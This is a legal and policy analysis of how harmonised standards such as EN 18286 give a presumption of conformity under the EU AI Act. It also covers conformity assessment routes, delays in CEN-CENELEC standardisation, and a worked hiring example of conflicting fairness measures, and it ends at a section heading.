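# Presumption of conformity through harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

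## What the presumption gives a provider, and how to rely on it

The presumption of conformity is a rule of European Union product law. If a company follows certain technical standards, the authorities must treat its product as meeting the legal requirements that those standards cover, unless someone shows otherwise. Article 40 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, extends the rule to AI. It matters most to providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is the company or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.

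An AI system can be high-risk under either Annex III or Annex I of the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires third-party assessment of the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or the 2026 Omnibus, narrowed the Annex I group. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also moved the start of the high-risk rules to December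 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I.

What a high-risk system must achieve stands in Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III:

- Article 9: a risk management process that runs through the system's whole life and covers health, safety and fundamental rights.
- Article 10: training, validation and testing data that are relevant and representative, with checks for bias.
- Article 11: technical documentation that demonstrates compliance.
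- Article 12: automatic logging of events.
- Article 13: instructions that let the deployer, meaning the organisation using the system, understand its output and its limits.
- Article 14: a design that lets people oversee the system and override it.
- Article 15: appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 17 is in Section 3, on the obligations of providers. It requires the provider to run a quality management system, which consists of written policies and procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, incident reporting and internal accountability.

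The wording is general on purpose. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and gives no figure. This way of legislating dates from 7 May 1985, when the Council, where the national governments sit, adopted a resolution on a "New Approach". Until then the European Community had tried to write technical detail into its directives, product by product, and the negotiations took years. Under the New Approach, legislation would set only essential requirements, meaning the results a product must achieve, and standards bodies would work out the technical detail. The standards would stay voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product made to them met the requirements. A manufacturer that didn't follow the standards would have to prove that its product complied. According to the *Blue Guide*, the European Commission's handbook on these rules, the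 New Legislative Framework now covers the laws made on this pattern. The AI Act is part of that framework.

### The conditions in Article 40(1)

Article 40(1) gives the presumption to high-risk AI systems that conform to harmonised standards, "or parts thereof", whose references the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption covers the Act's requirements only "to the extent that those standards cover" them. Article 40(1) also applies to general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build other systems. The codes of practice for those models give no presumption, as a recital of the 2026 Omnibus confirms.

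A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Private organisations write these standards. For AI, they are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies and committees. A standard takes legal effect when its reference is published, a step called citation. Tretow (2026) says harmonised standards gain practical force only through citation, and the JRC, the Commission's research centre, attaches the same condition to the AI standards. In a parallel decision on general product safety, the European Commission starts the presumption of conformity on the day of publication.

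Before relying on a standard for the presumption, a provider should check that it has been cited, as the first AI standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, shows. When the British standards body, BSI, launched its edition on 23 July 2026, its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The standard provided no presumption then, because it had not yet been cited. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records the citation on 14 October, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. A provider that relies on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, has no presumption either. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the Commission's AI Office judged ISO/IEC 42001 not fully aligned with the final text of the Act.

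The phrase "or parts thereof" means that a provider need not apply a whole standard. A provider that follows only the clauses on logging can claim the presumption for logging, if the standard covers Article 12. It must then prove compliance with the other requirements in another way.

Most mistakes are likely to be about how much of the law a standard covers. A standard can discuss a subject at length and still not cover the article on that subject. CEN harmonised standards therefore include an Annex ZA, a table that matches their clauses to provisions of the law. The Commission can also cite a standard with a restriction, so that part of the standard gives no presumption of conformity. The provider has to check both the annex and the citation against the clauses it has applied.

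### What the presumption changes

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Suppose an authority doubts whether the data behind a recruitment tool are representative. Without a cited standard, the provider has to justify its whole approach, including its choice of data, tests and bias threshold. If the provider has followed a cited standard that covers Article 10, it only has to show that it did what the standard requires. The authority must then produce evidence that the system still does not comply with the law. This is a real advantage where the legal test is a word like "appropriate", on which competent engineers may disagree. But the provider still needs records, such as test results and documentation, to show that it followed the standard.

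No one issues a certificate for the presumption, and a provider that relies on it must still carry out the conformity assessment that the Act prescribes, sign an EU declaration of conformity, and affix the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU rules. By signing the declaration, the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance. The presumption applies only to requirements of the AI Act, so a recruitment tool can satisfy every cited standard and still breach data protection or employment discrimination law.

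A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, can rebut the presumption through Article 79. If it has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system against the Act. If it finds a breach, it orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the operator does nothing, the authority can itself restrict or ban the system. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, and must say whether the failure lies in the system or in the harmonised standard. A provider can therefore follow a standard faithfully and still lose the presumption because the standard was inadequate.

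Article 82 applies even when the authority has evaluated a system and found that it complies with the Act, if the system still presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to another public interest. The authority must then require the operator to remove that risk, and conformity is no defence. The provider still has a finding that it did not break the law, which matters because breaching a provider's obligations can bring a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

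### When it also changes the assessment procedure

For some systems, a cited standard also determines who carries out the assessment. The Act has two main procedures. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation. Under Annex VII, a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a member state) examines both and issues a certificate, then audits the provider periodically.

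Biometric systems, in point 1 of Annex III, are the ones for which standards decide the matter. The point covers remote identification, categorisation by sensitive traits and emotion recognition, so far as the law permits them. Under Article 43(1), a provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself under Article 41) may choose between the two procedures. It must go to a notified body in four cases:

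- No harmonised standard exists and no common specifications are available.
- The provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist in place of a missing standard, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission cited the standard with a restriction. The notified body is then compulsory only for the restricted part.

A biometric provider that applies the standards only in part, as Article 40(1) permits, therefore loses its right to assess itself. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority and the procedure requires a notified body, the market surveillance authority acts as that body. Under the 2026 Omnibus, the Commission is responsible for any pre-sale third-party assessment of systems the AI Office supervises, which are mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group.

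Article 43(2) requires providers of all other Annex III systems to use internal control, whether or not they have applied a standard. For an exam-grading tool or a credit-scoring model, applying a cited standard makes the provider's own assessment easier to defend but does not change the procedure.

For products under Section A of Annex I, Article 43(3), as rewritten by the 2026 Omnibus, requires the provider to use the assessment procedure in the product's own law. That assessment must also cover Articles 9 to 15 and the quality management system. The same procedure applies if the product also falls under Annex III. Notified bodies already approved under those product laws may assess the AI requirements too, if their existing approval shows that they meet certain conditions on independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

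Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements, as EU toy law has long done. Under the amended Article 43(3), the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2 of the AI Act. Under the same subparagraph, high-risk status does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure, and no manufacturer has to choose a third-party procedure only because its product contains high-risk AI. These rules are in tension, and the best way to reconcile them is probably to read them as allowing self-assessment for a product with an AI component, but only if the manufacturer meets the standards condition for the AI part as well as for the rest. On that reading, a maker of toys with a high-risk AI component would need a notified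 body until the Commission cites standards for the whole of Section 2 or adopts common specifications.

The Omnibus moved machinery out of this group and into Section B of Annex I, where the AI Act applies only in small part. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Until machinery standards on AI are available, machine makers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards, so far as these cover the same requirements.

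### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 is a standard for organisations. A public draft from October 2025, catalogued as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), sets requirements for management responsibility, planning, staff competence, design and development, data management, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. In the draft, "quality" means meeting the regulatory requirements, whereas the general quality standard ISO 9001 also covers customers' expectations.

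A provider that follows clause 4.4 of the draft EN 18286 can end up with a sound procedure for choosing an accuracy test, but the standard doesn't specify which test to choose or what score is good enough. The clause requires a strategy for complying with each of seven essential requirements, which match Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. For each requirement, the provider selects a cited harmonised standard, common specifications, another standard or its own technical solution. In one of the draft's examples, a maker of AI fall detectors develops its own solution from an in-depth risk assessment.

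Descriptions of the standard sound broader than its legal coverage. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. The standard has to deal with data and risk management because Article 17 requires a quality management system to include procedures for both. But following the standard does not establish that the provider's data meet Article 10.

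According to a compliance vendor's account of the published standard, Annex ZA matches the standard's clauses to Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), and marks Article 17(2) to (4) as not covered. A provider should confirm this in its own copy before basing a compliance file on it. If the account is right, the gap in Article 17 is limited, because paragraph 1 contains the full list of what the quality system must include. Paragraph 2 adjusts the duty to the size of the provider, paragraph 3 lets companies fold it into a quality system that another law already requires, and paragraph 4 makes special arrangements for financial institutions. Coverage of Article 11 is much thinner. It includes only the first sentence, which requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before the AI system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The requirements for what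 the documentation must contain and demonstrate are in the next subparagraph.

It is also unclear whether a quality management standard can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management systems. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to the requirements "set out in Section 2", but Article 17 is in Section 3, so on a literal reading the standard gives no presumption for that article.

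Several documents support the literal reading. The European Commission's 2025 request for the standards describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15. CEN's draft likewise places the essential requirements in Section 2 and omits quality management from its list of them. Article 40(1) also refers to AI systems that conform to a standard, whereas EN 18286 sets requirements for the organisation behind the system. Smith wrote only that the draft would "hopefully" give a presumption for Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) is also cautious, describing the standard as giving companies "a clearer route to demonstrate conformity" with the Act, especially Article 17.

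On the other hand, the Commission requested a standard on quality management and then cited it, which would be odd if citation had almost no effect. The 2026 Omnibus also supports the wider reading. It added a subparagraph to Article 40(2) directing the Commission to request further standards that ease "joint compliance and presumption of conformity" with Sections 2 and 3 and with the product laws in Annex I. The drafters seem to have assumed that a presumption for Section 3 is possible.

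The literal reading is still the stronger one. The legislature amended Article 40(2) in July 2026 and left Article 40(1) alone, and an implementing decision that cites a standard cannot widen the law it implements. The courts have not settled the point because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. In practice, an authority would find it awkward to dismiss a standard that the Commission requested and cited for this purpose, and EN 18286 should count as strong evidence of compliance with Article 17 on either reading. A cautious provider will also keep a record of how its quality system meets each item in Article 17(1), so that it can still show compliance if the presumption does not apply.

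### Two providers in December 2026

Suppose two companies apply EN 18286 in full. One sells software that screens CVs and ranks applicants, which is a high-risk use under point 4 of Annex III. The exemption for minor tasks does not apply because the software profiles people. The other sells a system that identifies people in camera footage by comparing their faces with a database, which is remote biometric identification under point 1. EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard known to have been cited. The table follows the vendor's account of Annex ZA.

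| Article | Presumption from EN 18286 | What the CV-screening provider must still prove | What the biometric provider must still prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | None | It has identified and reduced risks such as unfair rejection | It has identified and reduced risks such as a false match |
| 10, data | None | Its data represent the applicants it will rank, and it has checked them for bias | Its face images represent the people whom the cameras will film |
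| 11, technical documentation | First sentence of paragraph 1: timing and updating | The content is complete and demonstrates compliance | The same |
| 12, logging | None | The system records the events needed to trace risks | The logs also show each period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and who verified it |
| 13, information for deployers | None | Employers can interpret the ranking and know its limits | Operators can interpret a match and know the error rates |
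| 14, human oversight | None | A recruiter can disregard or reverse the ranking | As a rule, two people can separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | None | Performance is appropriate and consistent | The same, including against manipulated images |
| 17, quality management | Paragraph 1, if the presumption extends to Section 3 at all | Compliance with paragraph 1, if it does not | The same |

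EN 18286 covers none of the eight articles in full and two in part. On the literal reading of Article 40(1), the presumption applies only to Article 11, and only to one sentence of it, about when to write the documentation and how long to maintain it. Both companies have so far paid for the same standard and received the same small legal benefit.

They differ in the procedure. Once the rules apply, the CV-screening provider will assess itself under Article 43(2), as it would have without EN 18286. It will have difficulty defending that assessment because it will have no presumption of conformity on bias, accuracy or oversight, the points a rejected applicant is most likely to complain about.

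If the Commission cites no more standards and adopts no common specifications, the biometric provider will need a notified body, even if it has applied all of the existing harmonised standard. Article 43(1) concerns standards used to demonstrate compliance with Section 2, and a standard that covers one sentence of that section cannot do so. The provider has a little room to argue otherwise, because Article 43(1) lacks the express condition in Article 43(3) that the standards cover every requirement in Section 2. But a company that skipped the notified body because of this argument would risk its access to the EU market.

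EN 18286 is still useful in that procedure, because the notified body must examine the quality management system against Article 17, and a system built on the cited standard gives it a familiar structure to audit. The notified body will also examine the technical documentation on Articles 9 to 15, where the provider has to show that it meets each requirement. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years. If the Commission cites standards for the rest of Section 2 before the certificate expires, and the provider applies them in full, the provider can choose internal control for its next assessment.

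## How a standard is requested, written and cited, and why the AI standards are late

How soon the two companies can rely on more than one standard depends on a procedure that the EU uses across its product laws. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the European Union's general law on standardisation, sets out this procedure. The Commission controls the beginning and the end, and the standards bodies control most of the steps in between.

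### From request to citation

A harmonised standard starts with a standardisation request, a Commission decision that sets the subjects, the requirements on content and a deadline. Before adopting it, the Commission must consult the standards organisations and the EU-funded groups that represent consumers, small firms and social interests, and put the draft to a committee of member state representatives. After adoption, CEN and CENELEC have one month to accept or refuse the request.

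Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide to accept a request, open the work items it needs or adopt the finished standard. Companies, researchers and campaign groups can help write the text, but they have no vote on these decisions.

JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC for AI, writes the drafts in working groups. Officials from the Commission's AI Office take part and comment on whether a draft meets the request, according to the committee's secretariat in *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to a Council of the EU working party. Once a working group has settled a draft, the national bodies put it out for public enquiry, collect comments in their own countries and vote. People can comment without belonging to their national body. Normally, the working group then reviews the comments, and the national bodies hold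 a second vote, the formal vote, on the final text.

The Commission and the standards organisations together assess whether the document complies with the request. For AI, the Commission now does its main check earlier. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission told JTC 21 in November 2025 that it would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry. An early check is useful because a fault found after the vote can send the text back for another round. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must cite it "without delay", which it does through an implementing decision in the Official Journal.

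A standard can still lose its legal effect after it is cited. Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. If the standard has not yet been cited, the Commission decides whether to cite it, cite it with a restriction or refuse. If it has been cited, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The member states' committee can block the Commission's decision on an existing citation, but before citation it only gives advice. Companies and campaign groups cannot object themselves, so they have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do it.

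### The two requests

The Commission made its first request for AI standards, C(2023) 3215, in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. The final Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, so JTC 21 had about nine months to align its drafts with a text that the legislature had changed since the request. By September 2024, CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays.

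On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with C(2025) 3871, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The ten subjects stayed the same: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Technical documentation, which Article 11 of the Act requires, has no standard of its own, so CEN and CENELEC have to cover it in the other standards, "particularly on the quality management system". EN 18286, the quality management standard, seems to cover only one sentence of Article 11. The rest will presumably be spread across other standards, and the draft on logging has a clause on technical documentation.

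Under the request, the standards should include test methods and objectively verifiable criteria where applicable, and each must list the legal requirements it does not cover. JTC 21 may build on international standards only if they are compatible with the purpose and approach of the Act. This rules out adopting existing ISO texts unchanged, which would have been the quickest solution.

The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision, and no requested standard had yet reached public enquiry. Expecting CEN and CENELEC to meet it seems unrealistic. The secretariat's presentation in September 2025 gave the deadline as August 2026, a more plausible date, but the decision itself sets 2025. Missing the deadline can cost the standards organisations money, because EU drafting grants are normally lump sums that depend on adopting the standards on time. The request expires on 28 February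 2027.

### EN 18286 from enquiry to citation

EN 18286 has gone through every step, including citation. The working group agreed unanimously on the draft on 14 October 2025, according to the November issue of the ETUC newsletter. The public enquiry began on 30 October, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, and closed on 22 January 2026, which is consistent with a twelve-week enquiry. Digital Policy Alert dates the approval to 12 July and the citation to 14 October.

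The enquiry lasted 84 days. Another 171 days passed before approval, and the Commission took 94 more to cite the standard, even though its officials had been following the drafting. The total is 349 days, or about eleven and a half months.

The national bodies probably held the formal vote as well. JTC 21's May 2026 draft on logging refers to the quality management text as "FprEN 18286", and CEN uses the prefix FprEN for a final draft that goes to formal vote.

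### The other standards

None of the other requested standards had come out by 21 October 2026, when a researcher last updated the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable. The most detailed account of each draft is almost a year old. The table's middle column follows the December 2025 issue of the ETUC newsletter. The right-hand column draws on the Parliament's briefing, a list of standards on the Luxembourg government site Portail Qualité, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the logging draft, *prEN 18229-1*.

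| Subject and article of the Act | Position in December 2025 | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (9), prEN 18228 | Working group finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text | Under development, September 2026 |
| Datasets (10) | Working draft due in late 2025 or early 2026 | Unpublished, October 2026 |
| Bias (10), prEN 18283 | Working draft due in late 2025 or early 2026 | Under development, September 2026 |
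| Logging (12), prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry due on 23 January 2026, in one draft with transparency and human oversight | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026, now on logging alone |
| Transparency (13), prEN 18229-2 | Part of the logging draft | Separate draft under development, September 2026 |
| Human oversight (14), prEN 18229-3 | Part of the logging draft | Separate draft under development, September 2026 |
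| Accuracy and robustness (15) | Enquiry due on 11 February 2026, as prEN 18229-2, a number that now belongs to transparency | Unpublished, October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (15), prEN 18282 | Full redraft after criticism from the Commission | Under development, September 2026 |
| Conformity assessment (43) | Draft due in December 2025, enquiry by February 2026 | Unpublished, October 2026 |

"Under development" covers everything from an early draft to a text awaiting its final vote, so some of these standards may be further along than the table suggests. JTC 21 is also working on supporting standards, for example on how to measure the accuracy of computer vision and language systems. An international standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by May 2026.

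### Why the standards are late

JTC 21 has repeatedly missed its forecast dates. In its April 2025 newsletter, the ETUC expected drafts to enter public consultation one after another over the summer, but warned of delays. The first entered at the end of October. The logging draft then reached enquiry four months late, and only after JTC 21 had removed two of its three subjects.

The committee's secretariat says the standards are late because they are technically complex and the first of their kind, because agreement among many interests takes time, and because many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard before. At the November 2025 meeting, the Commission blamed the delay mainly on a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations can be true, since a committee with about 200 participants at that meeting can still have too few who know both machine learning and how to draft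 standards. The December newsletter included an appeal for more contributions to the draft on datasets, which supports the Commission's view.

The Commission also contributed to the delay. It asked for standards before the requirements were final, and it demanded more than international standards offered. Its review of the cybersecurity draft found so many problems that the drafting team had to rewrite the text. The review may well save time in the end, but it shows that the drafters and the Commission were still far apart two and a half years after the first request.

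The drafts also depend on one another. The logging draft incorporates requirements from three other texts: EN 18286, the international logging standard and the unfinished risk management standard. A provider decides which events to log partly by identifying hazardous situations, so the logging standard needs risk management terms. If the risk management text changes, JTC 21 may have to revise the logging text too.

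### The exceptional measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the standards programme, stepped in during the autumn of 2025. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until it had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. At their meeting of 14 to 16 October they went further, as described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*:

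- A small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments".
- If the national bodies voted in favour at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without a formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, on which it would start work immediately after publication.

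The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Only EN 18286 is known to have met that target.

The case for speed is that the legal requirements will apply whether or not the standards are ready. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means, but a small one often can't. An imperfect standard would at least give both the same starting point, and JTC 21 could improve it later. CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. The Commission supported the decisions and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, had called the standards "long-overdue".

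Some experts in the working groups raised concerns, and the chair of JTC 21 drew up an implementation plan to take account of them. The basic objection is that Regulation 1025/2012 requires European standards to be "based on consensus", but a working group that receives a nearly finished text has much less influence than one that wrote it. The volunteers with the least time, often those from small firms and civil society, are likely to lose the most influence. Pressure for openness has grown since then. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) addressed how the standards bodies work.

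The small drafting group seems easier to defend than skipping the formal vote. Any committee needs a few people to write the draft, and the text still goes to the working groups and then to the public. Skipping the vote is legally possible because the national bodies will already have approved the text at the enquiry stage, but CEN and CENELEC would then publish it without acting on the comments they had just invited. If a comment revealed that a test for bias did not work, providers could follow the faulty test and claim the presumption until the next version appeared. That risk might be acceptable for a standard on logging formats, but it is a large risk to take with the standards on bias and human oversight just to save a few months.

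### How the delay changed the law

The rules for Annex III systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems a year later. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie both dates to the availability of standards and other support tools. Once the Commission had confirmed that adequate support existed, providers would have had six months to prepare for the Annex III rules and twelve for the Annex I rules. Even without that confirmation, the Annex III rules would have started by 2 December 2027 and the Annex I rules by 2 August 2028.

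Parliament and Council removed the link to standards and made the final dates fixed. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June, according to a footnote in the Council of the EU (2026) text. The 2026 Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old start date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus's recitals list late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 therefore gives Annex III providers sixteen more months and Annex I providers twelve.

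The Commission's design had the advantage of tying the start of the rules to the availability of the standards that providers would use to comply. If the standards had come early, the rules could have started early, and providers would have had a guaranteed period to apply the standards. But no company could have known its start date until the Commission announced it. The design would also have given some influence over that date to standards committees in which the regulated companies take part, so a company that wanted more time would have had a reason to keep raising comments.

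Fixed dates let companies plan and budget, let people affected by AI systems know when they can expect protection, and put pressure on the standards' drafters. But a fixed date can arrive before the standards do, as almost happened in August 2026. For Annex III, the choice of fixed dates probably makes little difference. Only one standard had been cited by October 2026, so the Commission could hardly have confirmed adequate support soon, and its own proposal would probably have led to a date close to 2 December 2027. On balance the legislature chose better, because it got roughly the same date without the uncertainty.

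The 2026 Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose a second postponement by late March 2027 for it to take effect before the Annex III rules start.

### Will the standards arrive in time?

The logging draft went to enquiry on 28 May 2026. If it takes 349 days to get from enquiry to citation, as EN 18286 did, the Commission will cite it around 12 May 2027. Providers would then have a little under seven months before 2 December 2027. This is a rough estimate, since it is based on only one standard.

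The catalogue entry points to a later date. It gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, which must be a forecast because the standard is unpublished. If citation again takes 94 days, as it did after the approval of EN 18286, it will come at the beginning of September, and providers will have three months. That may be enough time to adjust what a system records, but it would be very little for a standard on datasets, which could require a provider to collect new data and retrain its model.

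At the pace of EN 18286, a standard's enquiry has to open by 18 December 2026 for the standard to be cited by 2 December 2027. For the Annex I rules, the enquiry has to open by 19 August 2027. Skipping both the formal vote and the work on comments would save at most 171 days, moving the 18 December 2026 deadline to about 7 June 2027. The full saving is out of reach because even an unchanged text needs some time between the close of the enquiry and publication.

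EN 18286 is more likely to be a fast example than a slow one, although it was the first and everyone was learning. Its working group agreed unanimously, and it mostly specifies which procedures companies should have. The standards on bias, accuracy and human oversight require harder decisions about how to test a system, and they will probably attract more objections.

The request is also due to expire on 28 February 2027, before either estimated date for citing the logging standard, and a harmonised standard must be based on a Commission request. The Commission extended the expiry date in 2025, when it moved the deadline, and will probably have to extend or replace the request again. Even then, the biometric provider's timetable depends on the slowest draft, because the provider needs standards for all of Section 2 before it can assess itself.

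## Whether private bodies should decide questions of fundamental rights

Several of the standards that JTC 21 has yet to deliver deal with bias, human oversight and other matters on which drafting choices can affect people's rights. Unelected experts on a private committee make those choices, and whether that is acceptable depends partly on what they decide.

### One choice in a hiring system

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires experience in a trade with few women. Sixty of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. The provider has two versions of its screening tool, and each shortlists 90 people.

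| | Version A: men | Version A: women | Version B: men | Version B: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted, out of 100 | 52 | 38 | 45 | 45 |
| Qualified people shortlisted | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Unqualified people shortlisted | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |

Version A satisfies equalised odds: a qualified man has the same chance of being shortlisted as a qualified woman, and an unqualified man has the same chance as an unqualified woman. Version B satisfies demographic parity, which requires the tool to shortlist the same share of each group, but neither version satisfies both measures.

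Better engineering would not remove the conflict. Suppose a share *q* of a group is qualified, and the tool shortlists a qualified person with probability *t* and an unqualified person with probability *f*. It then shortlists *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f* of the group. Under equalised odds, *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, so their shortlisting rates differ by (*q*₁ − *q*₂)(*t* − *f*), which here is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. The gap closes only if the groups are equally qualified, or if the tool is as likely to shortlist an unqualified person as a qualified one, which would make it useless.

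Part of the problem is technical. Statisticians can work out how many applicants a test needs. With 60 qualified men and 40 qualified women, a tool that treats them identically will still show a gap of more than 16 points about one time in twenty, so a standard that allowed a gap of five points would require a much larger test. But the provider can't use statistics to decide which of the two measures to use or how large a gap to tolerate. Those are value judgements, and deciding who counts as "qualified" is partly a value judgement too. If the provider takes that label from the past ratings of biased managers, a tool that satisfies equalised odds will carry the bias forward.

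The law does not prescribe either version. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for requiring providers to deal with bias without naming a fairness measure. The 2026 Omnibus did not add one, as *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) points out, so providers, standards bodies and the courts that interpret discrimination law are left to choose. Under that law, a neutral-looking practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage needs an objective justification, which a court weighs on the facts. Version A would probably need one. Men could bring a claim over Version B if the provider achieved it by setting a lower threshold for women.

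### How the draft standard handles the choice

CEN's draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, has been published. DIN, the German standards body, lists an English version dated November 2026, which suggests that the public enquiry opened around then. If the draft moves at the same pace as EN 18286, the Commission would cite the standard in October or November 2027, only weeks before the Annex III rules start.

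The standard's scope covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, but mentions no maximum gap. It includes bias that is unwanted by the provider and the deployer, judged by what they have specified for the system. This suggests a process in which the provider decides what counts as unwanted. Article 10 of the Act, by contrast, concerns biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not the provider objects to them. The word "includes" leaves room for the standard to cover those biases too, and it must do so to give a presumption of conformity with the whole of Article 10.

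A standard can set thresholds for unfair bias. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes one from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre that does. However, that standard works only for tabular data and for systems trained on labelled examples, so it would not cover a tool that reads free-text CVs.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that no single threshold makes sense in every sector, since an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be dangerous in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to specify the methods and the evidence, and separate sector standards to set the thresholds. That seems right, but JTC 21's main task is to write the general standards, and until someone writes the sector standards, providers can choose their own thresholds.

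Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, conceded that a focus on process in standards "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". His comment appears in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting, said that a company can tick every box and "the harm may still be there".

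The Commission's review may push the other way. Its checklist for harmonised standards requires provisions clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices, and reproducible tests that show compliance objectively. A bias standard that let a provider pick whichever measure its tool happened to pass would be hard to reconcile with those criteria. A sensible middle course would be to require the provider to report several measures, state which one it prioritised and explain why. The provider would still choose, but an authority or a court could see and challenge the choice.

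### The objection that standards bodies become lawmakers

In 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies. The Act asks for "appropriate" accuracy and "representative" data, and whoever defines those words decides much of what companies must do. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board examine each new product law at the outset to make sure it does not delegate lawmaking in this way.

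Harmonised standards are legally voluntary, which is the usual reply to the objection that private bodies should not decide questions of fundamental rights. But a company that ignores the standards gives up the presumption of conformity. Karen Yeung, a law professor who has been involved in the AI standards process, considers the incentive to follow them too strong for most firms to ignore, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The reply is therefore more convincing for large companies than for small ones.

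The objection also applies more to some standards than to others. If JTC 21 set a five-point limit on the gap between groups, it would plainly be making a rule about discrimination. If it sets only a process, the provider makes that rule instead, with less scrutiny than a committee gets. Critics who get value judgements removed from the standards may therefore end up worse off unless a public body takes over those judgements.

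### The objection that rights are not like product safety

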